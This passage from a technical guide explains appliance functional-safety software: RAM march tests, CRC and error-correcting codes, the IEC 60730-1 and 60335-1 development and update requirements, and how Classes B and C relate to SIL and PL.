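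- Transition fault: the cell can't change in one direction. It may hold a 1 when the power comes on, but once the program writes a 0 there, it stays at 0.
- Coupling fault: one cell disturbs another. A change in the first cell may flip the second or force it to a fixed value, or the second may be forced to a value for as long as the first holds a 1 (or a 0).
- Address-decoder fault: an address reaches no cell or several cells, or two addresses reach the same cell.

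Suppose an address line in a washing machine sticks, so that the temperature limit and a counter for the drum's turns share the same memory cells. Every time the program updates the counter, it overwrites the limit. After 120 turns the limit is 120 °C, although every memory cell works correctly.

Stuck bits are the most common of these faults, at least in new chips. Van de Goor reports that of 1,192 defective chips examined, about 60% had stuck bits or had failed completely, and only about 2% had coupling faults. More than a fifth had faults that the examiners couldn't identify. These were manufacturing defects, so the proportions may be different in a ten-year-old washing machine.

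### Running March C- by hand

A march test goes through the memory cell by cell, reading and writing each one before it moves to the next. Microchip's *Background* gives the common March C- test in standard notation:

$$\{\Updownarrow(w0);\ \Uparrow(r0,w1);\ \Uparrow(r1,w0);\ \Downarrow(r0,w1);\ \Downarrow(r1,w0);\ \Updownarrow(r0)\}$$

Here $w0$ means "write 0", and $r0$ means "read, and expect 0". An upward arrow means the test starts at the lowest address, a downward arrow means it starts at the highest, and a double arrow means the order doesn't matter. The test performs all the operations inside one pair of brackets on a cell before it goes to the next cell. The full test performs ten operations on each cell.

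Suppose a memory has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and one coupling fault that forces cell 2 to 0 whenever cell 1 changes from 0 to 1.

| Part of the test | What happens | Cells 0 to 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $\Updownarrow(w0)$ | Every cell becomes 0 | 0000 |
| $\Uparrow(r0,w1)$ | Every read is correct | 1111 |
| $\Uparrow(r1,w0)$ | Every read is correct | 0000 |
| $\Downarrow(r0,w1)$, cell 3 | Reads 0, writes 1 | 0001 |
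| $\Downarrow(r0,w1)$, cell 2 | Reads 0, writes 1 | 0011 |
| $\Downarrow(r0,w1)$, cell 1 | Reads 0, writes 1, and cell 2 drops to 0 | 0101 |
| $\Downarrow(r0,w1)$, cell 0 | Reads 0, writes 1 | 1101 |
| $\Downarrow(r1,w0)$, cell 3 | Reads 1, writes 0 | 1100 |
| $\Downarrow(r1,w0)$, cell 2 | Expects 1 but reads 0: fault found | |

The test finds the fault at the 31st of 40 operations. Cell 1 also rose from 0 to 1 during $\Uparrow(r0,w1)$, but cell 2 still held a 0 then, so forcing it to 0 had no effect.

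This explains why the test goes through the memory in both directions. On the way up, a rising cell has 1s below it and 0s above it. On the way down, the reverse is true. So the disturbed cell, wherever it is, holds a 1 during one of the rises and a 0 during the other. The parts that write 0 do the same for falling cells. Each pass also reads a cell before writing to it, so the test detects a wrong value before erasing it. Van de Goor uses a similar argument to show that March C- finds every coupling fault between two cells unless a second fault hides it.

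The March B test also finds some of these hidden faults, but it needs 17 operations per cell. Microchip left the test out of its library because it takes longer and needs more code.

A memory cell can lose its value slowly, for example when a connection inside it is broken. A test that reads the cell straight after writing it will miss this fault, so the test has to write a value, wait and then read it. Van de Goor says 100 milliseconds is long enough for the chips he discusses. This wait is fairly easy to fit into the start-up test but awkward in an appliance that is already running.

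### Comparing the tests

March X is March C- without $\Uparrow(r1,w0)$ and $\Downarrow(r0,w1)$, which reduces it to six operations per cell. It misses the fault in the four-cell example because cell 1 now changes from 0 to 1 only once, and cell 2 holds a 0 at that moment.

The simplest checkerboard test writes alternating 0s and 1s, reads them back, and then repeats this with the opposite pattern. It detects stuck bits and many short circuits between neighbouring cells. However, if addresses 0 and 2 reach the same cell, the test still passes, because both addresses should hold the same value in either pattern. March X and March C- detect this fault because they write a 1 to address 0 and then read a 1 at address 2, which should still hold a 0.

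A walking-pattern test fills the memory with 0s, writes a single 1, and reads all the other cells to see whether any have changed. It then sets that cell back to 0, moves on to the next, and later repeats the process with a single 0 among 1s. GALPAT, short for "galloping pattern", also rereads the test cell after reading each of the others. This makes the address decoder jump between every pair of addresses, so GALPAT can find faults that appear only during a particular jump. March tests aren't normally designed to find these faults. According to *March iC-*, an article on extending March C-, march tests mainly target static faults such as stuck bits, and designers have to modify them to find certain breaks in the address decoder.

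The table assumes a 32-kilobyte memory that the processor reads as $n = 8{,}192$ four-byte words. It also assumes a 48 MHz clock and four clock cycles per access. March C- then takes $8{,}192 \times 10 = 81{,}920$ accesses, or 327,680 clock cycles.

| Test | Operations per word | Time for 32 KB | Faults found | Class that lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 4 | 2.7 ms | Stuck bits, some coupling, few addressing faults | B |
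| March X | 6 | 4.1 ms | Stuck bits, transition and addressing faults, some coupling | B |
| March C- | 10 | 6.8 ms | As March X, plus all coupling between two cells unless another fault hides it | B |
| Walking pattern | About $2n$ | 11 s | Stuck bits, addressing faults and most coupling | C |
| GALPAT | About $4n$ | 22 s | As the walking pattern, plus faults that depend on the jump between two addresses | C |

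Class B requires detecting DC faults, including stuck bits and shorts, in working memory. In a report on self-test routines from the chip maker NXP, VDE (2025) lists the acceptable measures as a periodic static memory test or a parity bit for each word. Checkerboard and march tests both count as static memory tests. In a report on another NXP library, VDE notes that the user can choose between March X and March C. So March C- detects more faults than Class B requires, and it adds only 2.7 milliseconds.

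Class C also covers faults where activity in one cell disturbs another, which Renesas' *Functional Safety Solutions Class C* calls "dynamic cross links". IEC's table accepts the walking-pattern test, the Abraham test (about 30 operations per cell), and a version of GALPAT that preserves the memory's contents. It also accepts several check bits per word, or a comparison between two memories or two processors.

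March C- isn't on that list, although it finds most of the coupling faults that the listed measures are meant to catch. The clauses VDE checked also allow unlisted measures that satisfy the same requirements, so a manufacturer could try to justify March C- for a Class C function. The assessor would probably ask about address decoder faults that appear only during certain jumps between addresses.

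### Testing a memory in use

The full start-up test erases everything in working memory, including the return address, which is where the processor continues after the test. This is one reason STMicroelectronics writes the test in assembly language, which lets the code store that address where the test won't erase it.

Once the appliance is running, the software tests a small block at a time:

```
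block interrupts
copy the block to a buffer
run March C- on the block
if any read was wrong: enter safe state
copy the buffer back to the block
allow interrupts
move on to the next block
```

The software should test the buffer first, since a faulty buffer would damage good data. The blocks also have to overlap because, according to Microchip's *Static RAM*, a test of separate blocks can't detect coupling between a cell at the end of one block and a cell at the start of the next.

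Suppose each step covers 64 new words and one neighbouring word on either side. March C- needs 660 accesses for these 66 words, and copying them out and back takes another 264. At four cycles per access, the step takes 77 microseconds. Testing all 128 blocks, one every 10 milliseconds, takes 1.28 seconds and uses less than 1% of the processor's time.

Blocking interrupts for 77 microseconds may be too long for a program that controls a motor. With 16 new words per step, the interruption falls to 21 microseconds, but the full cycle grows to about 5 seconds. Either cycle time would be short enough for the heater with the failed relay driver, where the plastic became unsafe after 17 seconds. IEC 60730-1 doesn't set a single detection time for all controls. According to VDE's checklist, the manufacturer declares one, the control must meet it, and the assessor judges during the fault analysis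 whether it is acceptable.

The home robot's guard is a harder case because a bit could stick in its stored speed limit just after the test has passed that block, and the guard may then use the wrong limit for 1.28 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 32 centimetres in that time. Storing an inverted second copy of the limit would let the guard detect the stuck bit sooner. STMicroelectronics recommends keeping the two copies in physically separate parts of memory, because radiation and electromagnetic disturbances usually corrupt only a small area.

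Small blocks also make GALPAT practical. Its running time grows with the square of the number of words it tests together, so a block of 64 words takes about 1.4 milliseconds, and 128 such blocks take about 0.17 seconds instead of 22 seconds for all the words at once. But testing in blocks misses coupling between words in different blocks, so the designer has to show that such words are too far apart on the chip to affect each other.

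In some older STM32 chips, consecutive addresses aren't always physically next to each other, so STMicroelectronics has a setting that makes its test follow the real layout. Testing a whole word at once can miss coupling between two bits of that word, because both bits change together. STMicroelectronics considers this acceptable because it places the bits of a word far apart on the chip.

A march test can't detect or repair a bit that flipped once and now works normally. The software copies the wrong value to the buffer, finds no fault in the cell and copies the wrong value back. A parity bit can detect this error because the hardware checks it on every read. On many STM32 chips, the parity bit covers the address as well as the data. STMicroelectronics still advises running the march test on these chips because software can't check during operation that the parity circuit works.

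### Checksums and the CRC

The simplest check for program memory is a checksum. The manufacturer adds up all the bytes and stores the total, and the appliance repeats the addition during use. Any single flipped bit changes the total, but two flipped bits can cancel out. Suppose a washing machine's program contains a temperature limit of 90 °C and a door delay of 20 seconds, which add up to 110. If the bit worth 4 changes from 0 to 1 in the first number and from 1 to 0 in the second, the limit becomes 94 °C and the delay 16 seconds. Both changes make the machine more dangerous, but the checksum doesn't detect them because the total is still 110.

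A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number called the generator, and uses the remainder instead of a total. The division replaces ordinary subtraction with "exclusive or", which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different bits, so it needs no borrowing or carrying.

To compute a three-bit CRC for the data 1101 with the generator 1011, add three zeros to the data and place the generator under the first remaining 1 each time:

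```
1101000
1011
-------
0110000
 1011
-------
0011100
  1011
-------
0001010
   1011
-------
0000001
```

The last three bits, 001, are the CRC. If the third data bit flips, making the data 1111, the same division leaves 111 instead of 001, so the check fails.

A three-bit remainder has only eight possible values, so about one in eight random corruptions would leave the right one by chance. For the sizes that appliances use, the chances are

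$$\frac{1}{2^{16}} = \frac{1}{65{,}536} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2^{32}} \approx \frac{1}{4.3\ \text{billion}}$$

Real faults often affect a few bits close together, and a CRC is particularly good at detecting these. According to Microchip's *Invariable Memory*, a CRC of $n$ bits detects any single burst of errors no longer than $n$ bits, so a 16-bit CRC always detects the error if all the damaged bits lie within a stretch of 16. A 16-bit CRC with the common CCITT generator, which Microchip uses, also detects any odd number of flipped bits.

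The same generator detects any two flipped bits if the data and its CRC together are no longer than 32,767 bits (just under 4 kilobytes). In a 64-kilobyte program with one 16-bit CRC, two flipped bits exactly 32,767 places apart would go undetected. This is unlikely, but a designer can rule it out by giving each 2-kilobyte section its own CRC or by using a standard 32-bit CRC for the whole program. Microchip's *Flash and EEPROM* recommends separate checks because they let the software check one section at a time.

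For Class B, the appliance must detect all single-bit faults in program memory, so a checksum is enough. For Class C, Renesas gives the requirement as "99.6% coverage of all information errors". The figure matches an eight-bit CRC, which misses one random error in 256. A 16-bit CRC covers more than 99.99%. IEC's table lists a CRC as acceptable for Class C, but not a plain checksum.

The check can be very fast if the chip has a circuit for it. On Microchip's tinyAVR 1-series, the circuit reads two bytes every three clock cycles, with about 20 cycles of overhead, so 32 kilobytes take about 2.5 milliseconds at 20 MHz. The processor stops during the check, so the designer has to schedule it for a moment when the appliance can do without the processor. STMicroelectronics instead checks 64 bytes at a time by default. At one block every 10 milliseconds, a 64-kilobyte program would take about ten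 seconds. If that is too long, the designer can check only the parts of the program that the appliance is currently using.

The self-test raises false alarms if the stored CRC is part of the data it covers, or if unused memory inside the checked range doesn't have a known value. STMicroelectronics fills that memory with 1s. With some development tools, a separate script adds the CRC after the compiler has finished, so an appliance loaded with the compiler's original file will fail its first self-test.

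### Error-correcting codes

When a CRC detects an error, the appliance normally has to stop, but an error-correcting code can repair small errors. The hardware stores several extra bits with each word, each recording the parity of a different selection of the data bits. When one bit flips, the pattern of mismatched parities is unique to that bit, so the hardware can identify it and flip it back.

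In STMicroelectronics' *Embedded ECC in F8H process automotive EEPROM*, a word has four data bytes and six check bits, or 38 bits in total. The code needs 39 different patterns, one for an error in each bit and one for no error. Five check bits would give only 32 patterns, so the code needs six, which give 64.

The code can correct only one wrong bit in each word. Two wrong bits may produce the same pattern as an error in a third bit, and the hardware then flips that correct bit and leaves three errors. A seventh check bit would let the hardware detect a double error and report it instead. A word that needs correcting at every read probably has a permanently failed cell, and the code could not correct a second failure in that word. The software can therefore count corrections and enter the safe state when there are too many.

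### What a correct CRC proves

When the CRC matches, the bits in program memory are almost certainly the ones the manufacturer used to compute it. The check also passes if the manufacturer loads last year's program with last year's CRC, or if someone deliberately alters the program and computes a new CRC to match.

VDE's report uses a different number, a SHA-256 hash, to identify the version of NXP's software package that VDE assessed. The hash is a 256-bit value that is extremely hard to reproduce with different data. Developers can compute the hash of the package they downloaded and compare it with the one in the report.

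A program can pass a hash or CRC check and still be wrong. The washing machine's mistaken delay of twenty seconds was already in the program when the manufacturer computed the CRC, so each self-test confirms only that the delay is still twenty seconds. Similarly, a CRC can detect corruption in a learned policy's weights, but not errors that were already there when training ended.

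## Preventing errors in the software itself

Self-tests do not detect systematic faults, such as the washing machine's 20-second delay, even when those faults have exactly the same effect as a hardware fault.

If a washer-dryer must disconnect its water heater above 95 °C, its program memory might store this limit as 01011111. If the bit worth 32 flips from 0 to 1, the limit becomes 01111111, or 127 °C. The same wrong limit could also come from the specification, if its author copied the wrong row of a table and used the dryer's hot-air limit of 127 °C. The programmer would then enter that number, and the factory would compute the CRC with it in place, so a CRC check would not detect the error.

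The memory holds the same eight bits in both cases. Water in an unsealed drum boils at about 100 °C, so it never gets hot enough to trigger the limit. If the ordinary temperature control fails as well, the heater can boil the water away and overheat.

| Self-test | Flipped bit | Wrong limit in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Registers, program counter and clock | Pass | Pass |
| Working memory | Pass | Pass |
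| Plausibility of the temperature reading | Pass | Pass |
| CRC of program memory | Fail, so the heater turns off | Pass |

*Control systems* is guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive on sites with major accident hazards. To guard against systematic faults, it recommends a well-managed life cycle, from hazard evaluation to later modifications, along with independence and diversity.

### Where control failures begin

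HSE also analysed 34 incidents in which control systems failed. It first published the analysis in 1995 and kept it unchanged in *Out of control* (2003), on the grounds that the findings still applied. The percentages below come from a trade-press report, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
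|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning (after the system entered service) | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

So in about 22 of the 34 cases, the main cause was present before anyone started using the system.

The sample is so small that moving one incident to another row changes both rows' shares by three percentage points. HSE wanted to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so its cases may include more avoidable mistakes than usual. HSE also sorted the incidents by stage, so the table doesn't give a ratio of systematic to random faults. For example, if a relay welds shut and nothing else can turn off the heater, an investigator might blame the specification for not requiring a second relay.

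Even so, the result is a good reason to check the specification at least as carefully as the code, because a machine whose code implements the 127 °C limit perfectly is still dangerous.

### A recall with a software remedy

In December 2022 Samsung recalled about 663,500 top-load washing machines in the United States. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Samsung Recalls Top Load Washing Machines Due to Fire Hazard*, the machines could short-circuit and overheat. Samsung had received 51 reports of smoking, melting, overheating or fire, about one for every 13,000 machines. Ten involved property damage, and three people reported injuries from inhaling smoke.

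The remedy was a software update, which machines connected to the internet downloaded automatically. Owners of machines without Wi-Fi could get a free dongle to plug in. CPSC told owners to stop using any machine that did not yet have the update.

Samsung's *Important Software Repair Announcement for Recall of Certain Top-Load Washers* (2022) locates the potential overheating in the control panel, but neither notice identifies the defect that causes it. The original program may have left a component switched on for too long. Alternatively, the panel may have had a weak connector or let in moisture, and the new program may detect the problem early enough to cut the power. The low rate of reports is consistent with either explanation, since a programming error that needs an unusual sequence of events would also cause problems only rarely.

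Samsung and CPSC therefore considered new software a sufficient remedy for a fire hazard, but the recall doesn't establish that a software error caused the hazard.

### The V-model

Annex H of IEC 60730-1 arranges software development in a V, shown as a figure in the relay text that IEC published in August 2026. Developers work down the left side from the safety requirements to the code, adding detail at each stage. They then work up the right side, testing first single modules, then combinations of modules, and finally the whole program. Each test checks the work at the same level on the left side.

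IEC lists example techniques for these stages in Tables H.3 to H.9. Annex R of IEC 60335-1 has a shorter set, which IEC adapted from IEC 61508-3.

| Stage | What the assessor asks for | An error it should catch | IEC 60730-1 | IEC 60335-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Specification of each safety function and its response time | No rule for a broken sensor | H.3 | R.3 |
| Architecture | Description of the modules, data flow and timing | A response that takes too long | H.4 | R.4 |
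| Module design | Each module's function, data and interfaces | Two modules that use different units | H.5 | R.5 |
| Coding | Source code and coding rules | A counter that overflows | H.6 | R.6 |
| Module test | Test cases and results for each module | A wrong comparison at the limit | H.7 | None |
| Integration test | Test cases and results for the combined modules | One module that delays another | H.8 | None |
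| Validation | Test cases, data and results for the whole program | A requirement that the program doesn't meet | H.9 | R.7 |

Annex R requires static analysis, which means examining a design or program without running it. The developer compares the code with the module design, and the module design with the architecture. Annex R has this requirement instead of separate tables for module and integration tests.

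In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, these development rules are the same for software that must control the faults in Table R.1 and software that must control those in Table R.2. Under Annex R, a Class C function therefore needs stronger self-tests than a Class B function, but not a stricter development process. This makes sense, because a wrong temperature limit is just as much an error in either class. All the stages depend on someone being able to write down what the software should do, which is harder for a trained network.

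### One requirement from specification to test

The washer-dryer's requirement is "disconnect the heater above 95 °C within 2 s". This sounds complete, but it doesn't settle whether the two seconds start when the water reaches the limit or when the software notices. It also leaves open whether the heater may come back on once the water cools. One technique in Table R.3 is a decision table, which helps because an empty row is easy to see:

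| Temperature reading | Heater |
|---|---|
| Valid, 95 °C or below | The wash program decides |
| Valid, above 95 °C | Off, until someone restarts the machine |
| Not valid | Off, until someone restarts the machine |

An author who thinks only about hot water tends to forget the last row. The specification must also describe the interfaces between software and hardware, and between safety functions and other functions. The list of required contents doesn't include the reason for choosing 95 °C, but a careful author will record the reason anyway.

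**Architecture.** The designer divides the two seconds among the parts of the system. Suppose the sensor lags the water by 0.8 seconds. The software takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and wants three bad readings in a row, which takes up to 0.3 seconds. The module that controls the relay may need another 0.1 seconds to respond, and the relay takes 0.02 seconds to open. The longest total is

$$0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 1.22 \text{ seconds}$$

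The developer must then check this architecture against the safety requirements by static analysis. Control flow analysis follows the order in which parts of the program can run, and data flow analysis follows each value from where the program writes it to where it uses it. In this machine, data flow analysis could reveal that the display module can overwrite the temperature. Walk-throughs and design reviews, in which colleagues go through the design together, are also acceptable.

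Errors can arise in module design when two modules use different units. For example, one module may read a water temperature sensor while another compares the reading with a limit of 95 °C. If the sensor module supplies whole degrees but the limit module expects tenths of a degree, water at 98 °C arrives as 98, the limit module compares it with 950, and the heater stays on. Table R.5 lists a "fully defined interface" among its techniques, and a complete definition includes the unit.

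**Coding.** A programmer might write the limit module like this, with the temperature in tenths of a degree:

```
every 0.1 s:
    if the reading is not valid or temperature > 950:
        count = count + 1
    else:
        count = 0
    heater_allowed = (count < 3)
```

This code has two mistakes. First, the heater comes back on when the water cools, although the specification requires a restart. Second, if the counter has only eight bits, it goes from 255 back to 0, so during a long fault the module would allow the heater to run for 0.3 seconds out of every 25.6.

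A reviewer who compares the code with the decision table should find the missing restart. The standard also recommends defensive programming, which includes range checks. A check that stops the counter at 3 would prevent the overflow.

Table R.6 restricts other common sources of error. It limits pointers, which hold memory addresses and can send the program to the wrong location. It also limits recursion, in which a routine calls itself, because repeated calls can overflow the stack. The program may not request memory while running unless the compiler ensures that enough will be available or adds checks.

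**Module test.** The tester runs the limit module by itself and supplies readings of 94.9, 95.0 and 95.1 °C, followed by an invalid reading. Values on either side of a limit are useful because programmers easily confuse "above" with "at or above". To find the mistakes in the code, the tester also has to supply readings that fall again and readings that stay high for at least half a minute, because a ten-second test would miss the overflow.

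In the **integration test**, the developer combines the modules and runs them on the real chip. Suppose the display module blocks all other work for 0.9 seconds whenever it draws a long message. The heater may then take 2.12 seconds to turn off, even though each module passed its own test.

**Validation.** The finished program has to meet the safety requirements in simulations of normal operation, anticipated events, and undesired conditions that require the system to act. For the heater, these could be an ordinary hot wash, a dip in the mains voltage, and a temperature control that fails to switch off. If the engineer simulates the sensor with an adjustable resistor, they have to add 0.8 seconds to the measured time because the test leaves out the sensor's lag.

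The mistaken 127 °C limit would pass all of these stages. The code matches the module design, which matches the architecture, which matches the specification. During validation, the engineer simulates a reading of 128 °C and the heater turns off, as the specification requires. A test with real water would expose the mistake because the limit would never turn the heater off. The abnormal-operation tests on the finished appliance might also expose it, if one of them lets the water overheat. Otherwise, someone has to check the source of the 127 °C figure to find the mistake.

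This is the weakest point of the process in Annex R, since HSE found the largest share of primary causes in the specification. An assessor with time for only one extra question should probably ask the reason for each limit.

Annex R also requires developers to make the design and code traceable to the requirements. They usually do this by numbering each requirement and repeating the number in the design, code and test records. An assessor can then trace the 95 °C requirement to its test result, or trace a puzzling line of code back to the reason it is there. If a requirement's number doesn't appear in any test record, the requirement may be untested.

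### Tools, versions and hardware

The same source code can produce different programs if the developer changes the compiler's settings. The specification therefore has to name the compiler and record settings such as optimisation, memory layout and clock rate. It must also describe the linker, the tool that joins the compiled modules into one program.

The developer must give every version of every module a unique identity. Otherwise, a laboratory might test version 2.3 of the limit module while the factory installs version 2.2, in which the counter still overflows. The CRC wouldn't detect the mix-up. Intertek expects documents to carry version numbers and dates. It says certification also leads to controls on firmware versions in production, tests of safety functions on the production line, and follow-up evaluations.

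Hardware can have design errors too. If the sensor circuit reaches the top of the converter's range at 94 °C, the software will never read 95 °C, however hot the water gets. A software test that supplies numbers directly to the limit module would miss this error because it bypasses the sensor circuit.

Table H.10 of IEC 60730-1 covers combinations of analytical measures during hardware development. For the sensor circuit, an engineer could inspect the diagram, calculate the voltage at 95 °C, and then measure it on a real board. Intertek lists the hardware documents a manufacturer must supply: circuit diagrams, wiring diagrams, a parts list, and an analysis of how each component can fail. Annex R has no counterpart to Table H.10.

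### Changes after approval

A small change can undo a careful design. Suppose electrical noise makes some washer-dryers shut down unnecessarily, and a programmer makes the software wait for sixteen bad readings in a row, instead of three, before shutting down. The fix appears to work because the false shutdowns stop, but the wait grows from 0.3 to 1.6 seconds, which increases the longest response time from 1.22 to 2.52 seconds.

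Clause R.3.4.2 sets out a procedure for changes like this:

1. Write a modification request that names the hazards the change may affect, the change itself and the reasons for it.
2. Analyse how the change would affect functional safety.
3. Specify the change in detail, including suitable tests.
4. Make the change as planned.
5. Assess the result using those tests.
6. Document everything.

In this example, step 2 should catch the problem, because the analysis must trace the extra delay through to the two-second limit. If the programmer overlooks that connection, step 5 may not help. The assessment may include retesting the changed modules, retesting other modules that the change affects, and validating the whole system again. The clause doesn't require all three for every change, so someone who believes the change affects only the noise filter may test only that.

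HSE traced about seven of its 34 incidents to changes after commissioning, so even a small change is worth analysing properly. For the washer-dryer, repeating the response-time test would take a few minutes and reveal the mistake.

### Remote updates and security

Manufacturers can now change the software in appliances they sold years ago. Annex U of the appliance standard has rules for these updates and for network communication, but it generally doesn't cover privacy.

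Clause U.3.8 requires the appliance to check, before installing an update, that the file arrived undamaged and that the version suits the appliance. The checking software must control the faults in Table R.1, so that a stuck bit in the checking routine doesn't let a damaged file through. An intact, compatible program with a 127 °C limit would still pass these checks, but Clause U.3.10 also requires the appliance to comply with the whole standard during and after the installation.

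The home robot is hard to keep safe during an update because its guard can't protect anyone while the guard's program is being replaced. The robot should therefore first park the arm, apply the brake and cut the drive power. The guard can also keep the old program until the new one has passed its start-up tests. The manufacturer should also test the robot's programs together, because a new program for the guard may not work properly with an older one in a motor controller.

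Clause U.3.9 requires permission from the person responsible for the appliance before each update is installed, unless that person has switched on automatic updates. The approval requirement protects owners from unwanted changes, but it can also delay a safety repair. If the Samsung washing machines had needed approval for each update, an owner who ignored the request would still have had a hazardous machine.

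The other requirements in Annex U mostly concern who can communicate with the appliance and what happens when communication fails:

- The software for public networks must be in separate modules from the software that the appliance needs for safety.
- The appliance and the other party must each prove their identity by cryptography before remote communication begins.
- The cryptography must be part of the appliance or its accessories, so the manufacturer can't leave it to the owner's router.
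- The appliance must detect messages that are incomplete, or that have the right format but an unexpected value.
- The appliance must handle messages from several sources at once without creating a hazard.

Annex U also requires that safe operation not depend on remote communication. A robot maker may want to run the learned policy in a data centre, but the guard still has to stop the arm safely when the Wi-Fi fails. If the laboratory has any doubt, it switches off the remote communication and repeats the relevant tests.

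IEC 60730-1 has a similar table of defences, Table H.11. Both standards treat unauthorised access as a possible cause of the hazards they already cover. An intruder who raises the heater's limit to 127 °C creates the same danger as the flipped bit or the mistaken specification.

### What process evidence is worth

The obvious criticism of this approach is that much of the evidence concerns how people developed the software rather than whether it is correct. A manufacturer can hold every review, fill in every form and still approve a program that uses the wrong temperature. No one can calculate from the documents how likely the program is to contain a dangerous error, either.

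The standard also leaves a lot to judgement. The techniques in Tables R.3 to R.7 are only examples, so one manufacturer may analyse every path through the limit module while another holds a short design review, and both could pass. The national foreword to the Indian edition warns that compliance is "not in itself a complete guarantee either of safety or performance", but the reason it gives is that a general standard can't cover every detail of every appliance.

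Part of the reply is that validation does test the software itself. For a small module, testing can even be exhaustive. The corrected limit module takes a temperature from a 12-bit converter and a signal for whether the reading is valid, and its counter stops at one of four values. This gives

$$4{,}096 \times 2 \times 4 = 32{,}768$$

combinations, which a computer can run through in seconds. A whole washing-machine program has far too many combinations for this. Reviews and coding rules are useful there because they can find a missing row or a risky construction without waiting for the unlucky input that would reveal it. But even the exhaustive test only compares the module with its specification.

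HSE's study only partly supports this reply. According to FMLink, HSE's booklet shows how straightforward precautions could have prevented the incidents, but that judgement was made after the fact. A stronger test would compare the accident records of manufacturers that follow these procedures with those of similar manufacturers that don't.

A manufacturer shouldn't rely on the development process alone. HSE's guidance also recommends independence and diversity, and the washer-dryer can have both at little cost. A bimetal cut-out on the heating element would still disconnect it if the water boiled away, even if the same wrong figure, 127 °C, appeared in the specification, the code and every test report.

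## Relating the classes to safety integrity and performance levels

The home robot's maker may buy a motor controller certified to safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and build the guard around a chip with a Class B self-test library. An assessor who works with performance levels (PL) can use the SIL certificate almost directly, because SIL and PL both depend on a failure rate. The Class B report is harder to use because it shows which faults the software detects, but not how often the hardware fails.

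### The failure rates behind SIL and PL

IEC 61508 and IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery, use safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849-1, which also covers machinery, uses performance levels (PLs). Both kinds of level apply to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the part that removes the power, and both limit its PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed.

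| PFH | PL | SIL | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | a | None | 1.1 years |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | b | 1 | 11 years |
| $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | c | 1 | 38 years |
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | d | 2 | 114 years |
| $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | e | 3 | 1,140 years |

Even these low rates matter because manufacturers sell robots in large numbers. If 10,000 robots ran day and night, each with a guard whose dangerous failure rate was $10^{-6}$ per hour, about 88 guards would fail dangerously each year.

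The PL bands apply only to functions that must act more than once a year. For rarer demands, ISO 13849-1 refers designers to IEC 61508, according to the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) overview *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). A fan heater's cut-out may act only once in its life, so its maker can't simply read a PL from the table. The robot's force limit will probably act much more often.

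### What ISO 13849-1 adds to structure

ISO 13849-1 sorts structures into five categories, each with a highest possible PL:

| Category | Structure | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel that follows basic safety principles | b |
| 1 | One channel made of well-tried components | c |
| 2 | One channel with regular tests | d |
| 3 | Two channels that tolerate any single fault | e |
| 4 | Two channels that also tolerate a build-up of undetected faults | e |

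A Class B control with one channel and periodic self-tests resembles Category 2. To find its PL, the designer also needs component failure rates, diagnostic coverage and evidence about common-cause failures.

**Component failure rates.** The designer starts with each part's mean time to dangerous failure, or MTTF<sub>D</sub>. If the rate is constant, the dangerous failure rate is

$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{\text{MTTF}_D}$$

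The rates of all the parts in a channel add up. If the guard's sensor circuit has an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of 200 years, its processor 100 years and its output circuit 200 years, the channel has

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{200}} = 50 \text{ years}$$

A mean time to dangerous failure of 50 years means that among 500 working guards, about ten a year will fail dangerously, not that each guard will last 50 years. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) recommends taking the figures from the component's manufacturer first and from databases second. Databases often don't separate dangerous failures from safe ones, so designers usually assume that half are dangerous.

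**Diagnostic coverage (DC)** is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

Here $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of detected dangerous failures and $\lambda_{DU}$ is the rate of undetected ones. The formula weights each fault by how often it occurs. If a control has ten possible faults and its tests catch nine, the coverage is 90% if all ten are equally common, but only 50% if the tenth causes half of the dangerous failures.

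**Common-cause failures** disable both channels at once or, in Category 2, the channel and its tests. ISO 13849-1 lists eight countermeasures worth 100 points in total, and a design in Categories 2 to 4 needs at least 65. Separating the signal paths earns 15 points, using different technologies earns 20, and protecting against contamination and electromagnetic interference earns 25. Each countermeasure earns either all of its points or none.

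Hauke and colleagues explain that the standard's calculations take 65 points to mean that 2% of a channel's dangerous failures have a shared cause, the same one in fifty as in the earlier example of water on the circuit board. At 10% or more, the second channel has almost no benefit.

### Why Classes B and C have no number

The tables for Classes B and C list faults and acceptable measures against them, but set no limit on how often a fault may occur. Intertek says an Annex H evaluation covers component reliability, but gives no target failure rate for either class.

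Suppose two fan heaters have the same program and the same self-tests, but one has an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of 200 years and the other 20. Both can pass a Class B assessment, because both detect the listed faults and switch off. With the same diagnostic coverage, the second heater will have about ten times as many undetected dangerous failures.

The grades also depend on different facts about the hazard. IEC 60730-1 puts the hazard of a crushed hand in Class B and that of an explosion in Class C. ISO 13849-1 uses a risk graph based on how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. If a home robot's arm could cause permanent injury and people are often near it, the graph gives PL e if they can hardly avoid the harm and PL d if they usually can.

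According to DGUV, the 2023 edition lists five factors for judging whether people can avoid harm. An unfavourable speed, a lack of space to get away, or a hazard that is hard to notice is each enough to conclude that they can't. The user's skill and the complexity of operation count only when combined with other unfavourable factors. So the required PL can be higher if a toddler may be standing against a wall, even though the class under IEC 60730-1 stays the same.

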